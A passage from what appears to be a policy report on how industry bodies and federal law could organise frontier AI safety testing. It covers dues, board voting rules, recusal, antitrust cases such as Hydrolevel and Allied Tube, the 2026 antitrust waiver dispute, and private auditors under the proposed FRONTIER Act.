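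Spending is also easy to measure. The July version of the bill applied its strictest duties only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the previous 36 months, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but had almost no revenue would have been exempt. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that a revision outlined in November sets the threshold at $5 billion of spending, with no mention of a revenue test, so it would probably cover that start-up. Both versions would exempt a developer that built a very capable model while spending little.

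A high membership threshold helps small companies when membership is mandatory, because they avoid the cost. In a voluntary body that writes the industry's standards, it leaves them without a vote.

Open application formally excludes no organisation. Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP* reports that the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which lets companies share patents on AI models, accepts almost any organisation that signs its agreement. A small company may still be unable to spare an engineer for meetings. Open entry also admits companies that lag on safety, and it makes it easier for a member to bring in allies to win a vote.

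A body can have different rules for who must test their models and who may help write the tests. It could require testing only for models above a certain capability, but let any company apply to help write the tests. Cohere, for example, could then vote on a standard before its models were powerful enough to fall under it.

### Who pays

Suppose a body needs $20 million a year and has two members, one with annual sales of $50 billion and the other with $200 million.

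| Method | Large company pays | Share of its sales | Small company pays | Share of its sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat dues | $10 million | 0.02% | $10 million | 5% |
| Dues by revenue | $19.92 million | 0.04% | $0.08 million | 0.04% |
| Public funding | Nothing directly | – | Nothing directly | – |

Flat dues suit a body that costs little to run. SAIL charges $25,000 a year at every level of membership, with possible discounts for young companies. The small company in the example could easily afford that. But a hundred members would raise only $2.5 million a year, less than the Frontier Model Forum took in during 2025 and far too little for large-scale tests.

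Dues based on revenue are fairer to the small company, but they leave the body dependent on the large one. If the large company left, the body would lose 99.6% of its income, compared with half under flat dues. A contract could oblige a departing member to keep paying for two or three years, which would at least let the staff finish an investigation. Founders can also refuse to link votes to dues, since the large company would otherwise hold 99.6% of the votes.

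Total revenue is also a strange measure of how much a company should pay for AI safety. Google earns much of its money from advertising, so it could pay far more than Anthropic for models that are no more dangerous. INPO charges by the reactor, which is closer to what creates the risk. The AI equivalent might be to charge by the computing power a company uses for training.

Public funding frees the body from relying on its members for money but makes it depend on politicians, who can cut its budget after an election or an unwelcome finding. A compulsory levy on developers, much like FINRA's fees, is a compromise because the industry pays but no company can stop paying by resigning.

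### Counting votes

Suppose the Standards Authority's three founders each have one seat, and a new rule needs two-thirds of all seats.

| Seats on the board | Votes needed | Votes available if the founders object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, since two-thirds of 7 is 4.67 | 4 | The founders block the rule |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | The rule can pass |

In general, outsiders can override a bloc under a two-thirds rule only if the bloc holds no more than a third of the board's seats.

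The nine-seat board needs all six outsiders to pass a rule the founders oppose, so the founders can block it by persuading one outsider. Counting only the votes cast doesn't help much. If one outsider is ill, the rule needs six votes out of eight, and only five outsiders are there to vote. A board of twelve could pass the rule by eight to four even if one outsider voted against it.

A two-thirds voting requirement makes existing arrangements harder to change. A new body has no rules, so at first the requirement helps companies that want none. Once the body has adopted a strict rule, the requirement makes that rule harder to weaken. The founders could therefore let a simple majority adopt a safety rule or open an investigation, but require two-thirds to relax a rule. Four outsiders on a seven-seat board could then adopt a safety rule or open an investigation even if the founders objected.

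The founders might still not comply. The chairs of the Do Not Track group overruled the advertisers but could not make them honour the decision, and a voluntary AI body would have the same problem after a vote of four to three.

### Outsiders, recusal and changing jobs

A majority of outside directors may not be independent if the founders appoint them and decide every year whether to keep them, because a director who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy the founders. A single fixed term removes that reason. Letting universities or consumer groups nominate some directors would also help.

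Recusal means that a director with a stake in a decision leaves the room and doesn't vote. On a small board, this can leave too few directors to hold a valid vote. Suppose a seven-seat board includes three founders and needs five directors present to vote. If all three founders properly withdraw from a decision about their own products, only four directors remain and the board cannot act. The minimum attendance should therefore be calculated from only the directors who are eligible to vote.

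Staff are harder to insulate, because a ban on everyone who has worked for a member would exclude most of the experts. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors would suit a joint body's staff too. A recruit could start work at once but stay away from a former employer's cases for two years. An evaluator who owned shares in that employer would also have to sell them, since waiting doesn't remove a financial interest. A waiting period before staff leave to join a laboratory matters as well, because an evaluator who hopes for a job there may go easy on it.

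### Hydrolevel: a competitor interprets the code

Two US Supreme Court cases show what can happen without these precautions. The first concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit that publishes a safety code for boilers. Most states have written the code into law. One paragraph of the code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

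1. A company called McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, whose device included a time delay.
2. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and a colleague met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay.
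3. James drafted the letter, Hardin suggested changes, and the colleague signed it. The society's staff passed the question to Hardin, who wrote the answer himself without consulting the rest of the subcommittee.
4. The answer, on the society's official paper, implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying one.
5. Hydrolevel found out in 1972 and complained. The society then said that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers' doubts persisted.

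Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled, but the society did not, and in 1982 it lost in the Supreme Court, six to three. The Court held the society liable because James and Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. A jury had put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million, which antitrust law allows to be tripled.

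An interpretation of the code damaged Hydrolevel without any change to the code's text. An AI standard will need interpretation at least as often. If a standard requires a model to refuse dangerous requests "reliably", an official may have to say whether 94% is enough, and the answer could delay a competitor's product by months. At a minimum, a body should publish such questions with the names of the people who wrote them, have more than one person answer, and keep competitors out of the process.

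### Allied Tube: a packed meeting

The second case was about conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law, and the code approved steel conduit. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding its product. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal went to the members' annual meeting, where it needed a simple majority.

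Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met other steel interests to plan a response. They recruited 230 people to join the association, travel to the meeting and vote no. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership and registration.

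The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. It would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

Allied argued in court that because governments so often adopt the code, this was political lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1988, by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the association was a private body, not a legislature, that its members included companies with money at stake, and that Allied had helped make the decision rather than just argue for it. The Court upheld a verdict against Allied for the harm the code itself did in the marketplace, apart from any harm caused by governments adopting it.

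Expert approval and a large, open membership did not protect Indian Head. Giving each company and its affiliates one vote between them, and limiting voting to people who had joined well before the meeting, would have made the meeting much harder to pack. The ruling also means that AI companies that rig a private vote on a standard can't count on defending it as lobbying, even if they hope governments will adopt the standard.

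### When a safety rule breaks antitrust law

Hydrolevel and Indian Head were competitors harmed by a standard. A joint safety rule can also harm customers if every company's product arrives later, costs more or is worse as a result.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

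A bare promise among competitors to develop AI more slowly looks like a restriction on output, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous construction. The Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint safety research that leaves each company free to set its own timetable. Applied to what AI companies have discussed, the principles suggest a rough order of risk:

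| What the companies do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company admits embedded evaluators on its own | Little, because there is no joint decision |
| Members warn each other about a jailbreak | Low, if they don't discuss prices, customers or release plans |
| Members use a common test, and each decides what to do about its result | Usually low |
| Members refuse a certificate to any model that fails the test | Higher, especially if customers demand the certificate and competitors set the pass mark |
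| Members agree to delay every release or limit computing power | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The rules most likely to slow a dangerous race are therefore also the riskiest to agree privately.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge it by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. A 2004 amendment extended this protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

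Companies have had little official guidance on what cooperation antitrust law allows. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The two federal antitrust agencies began work on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July. The old guidelines listed some kinds of cooperation the agencies would not normally challenge, and a policy group has proposed similar treatment for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably exceed that share.

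### The dispute over a waiver

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, possibly including "waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

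Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, then said that OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays from Bloomberg.

The two companies' positions conflict less than they seem to, because both could be right about different conversations. The talks Lehane described appeared to concern safety, not an agreement to slow down. Companies can probably discuss a common test without an antitrust waiver, but agreeing to delay their next models is much riskier.

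On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They want triple damages and an order to stop.

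The case may well fail, because the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and several chief executives can favour a slower pace without having agreed on one. Still, a lawyer who reads the complaint may advise a client to say less about safety in public, and perhaps to stay away from the meetings.

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have raised concerns that the waiver would help the largest companies most, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that the Trump administration called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Koenig describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the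 Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), and Max von Thun told Tom's Hardware that companies should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel".

The boiler case gives these fears some support. Hydrolevel could sue because antitrust law covered the conversations that hurt it. Under a badly drafted antitrust waiver, a small AI developer harmed in the same way might be unable to sue.

A narrower exemption would cover only the exchange of information. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not passed the final bill in late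 November, so it was uncertain whether the exemption would become law. The exemption would strengthen the legal basis for the Frontier Model Forum's warnings, but as described it wouldn't cover an agreement to delay a model.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust specialists it consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, while agencies could amend their guidance.

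A letter would reassure companies about the Justice Department, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so the September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the companies had received one. If the government wants all developers to wait 60 days before a release, it can order each of them to wait, without any company having to make an agreement with its competitors.

### Private auditors under public law

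Lawmakers can also leave the inspections to private auditors but make them a legal duty. This needs no joint company body at all.

State laws vary in strictness. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required safety frameworks and critical incident reports from large developers. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to hire any. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028. In June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI had urged Congress to build on state measures including the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supports.

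The FRONTIER Act would create a national system. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to Amuse on X, the July version would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

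The White House accord and Responsible Care's certificates lack that second judgement, so a company that follows a weak plan can pass under either. A verifier who judged whether the plan was adequate should fail that company.

The July bill also carried a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A violation that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million, while California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

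Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Revocation may work well for common problems, such as models that leak data. It is less convincing as a safeguard against catastrophes, which are so rare that a careless verifier could keep its licence for years by luck. Commerce would therefore need to repeat some of the tests itself. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make a company fix a weakness before disaster is imminent.

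Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on the subject, thinks private audits alone aren't enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The X account Amuse worries more that there will be too few licensed verifiers and companies will have to queue for an assessment. A government agency could have the same bottleneck.

None of this was federal law by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, on 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The current Congress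 ends in early January, so unless it acts before then, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

Trahan's office said the earlier version would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, whereas the revised one would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Illinois's annual audits, due in 2028, might therefore survive under the revised version but not the earlier one.

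### Who pays the auditor?

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't remove the auditor's conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The conflict could be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting, because verifiers would have so few clients. Suppose a verifier has three developers as clients, each paying $5 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the verifier loses a third of its income. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can withstand losing one much more easily.

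Trahan's revised outline sets out two stages for choosing auditors. According to Kasanmascheff, developers would at first choose their own assessors. These assessors would have to meet independence standards and would have access to internal models and staff. Once enough licensed assessors were available for a category of risk, Commerce would assign them. If an assessor found a weakness and the company didn't fix it, Commerce could, after a hearing, order the company to act.

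Assignment is an improvement because a company could no longer replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one. But the first stage could last a long time. Assessors need clients before they can hire and train people, and the developers would decide which assessors got those clients. By the time Commerce took over, the surviving assessors might be the ones the developers liked. A fixed date for the change would limit this problem, though it would risk leaving some companies without an assessor.

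Assigning assessors also leaves open how to pay them. The developers can reasonably pay, since their products create the need for the work. The safest way would be for each developer to pay a set fee into a fund, which Commerce would use to pay the assessors at fixed rates. A company then couldn't reward a favorable report or delay payment for a critical one.

The assessors would instead depend on Commerce. That could be a problem under a president who has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes", as The Straits Times quoted him in September. An official who wanted to suppress an awkward finding could assign the next job to someone else. Random assignment among qualified assessors would make this harder. The July bill's annual report by Congress's audit agency covered only assessors' independence from the AI industry, but it could easily cover their independence from Commerce as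 well.
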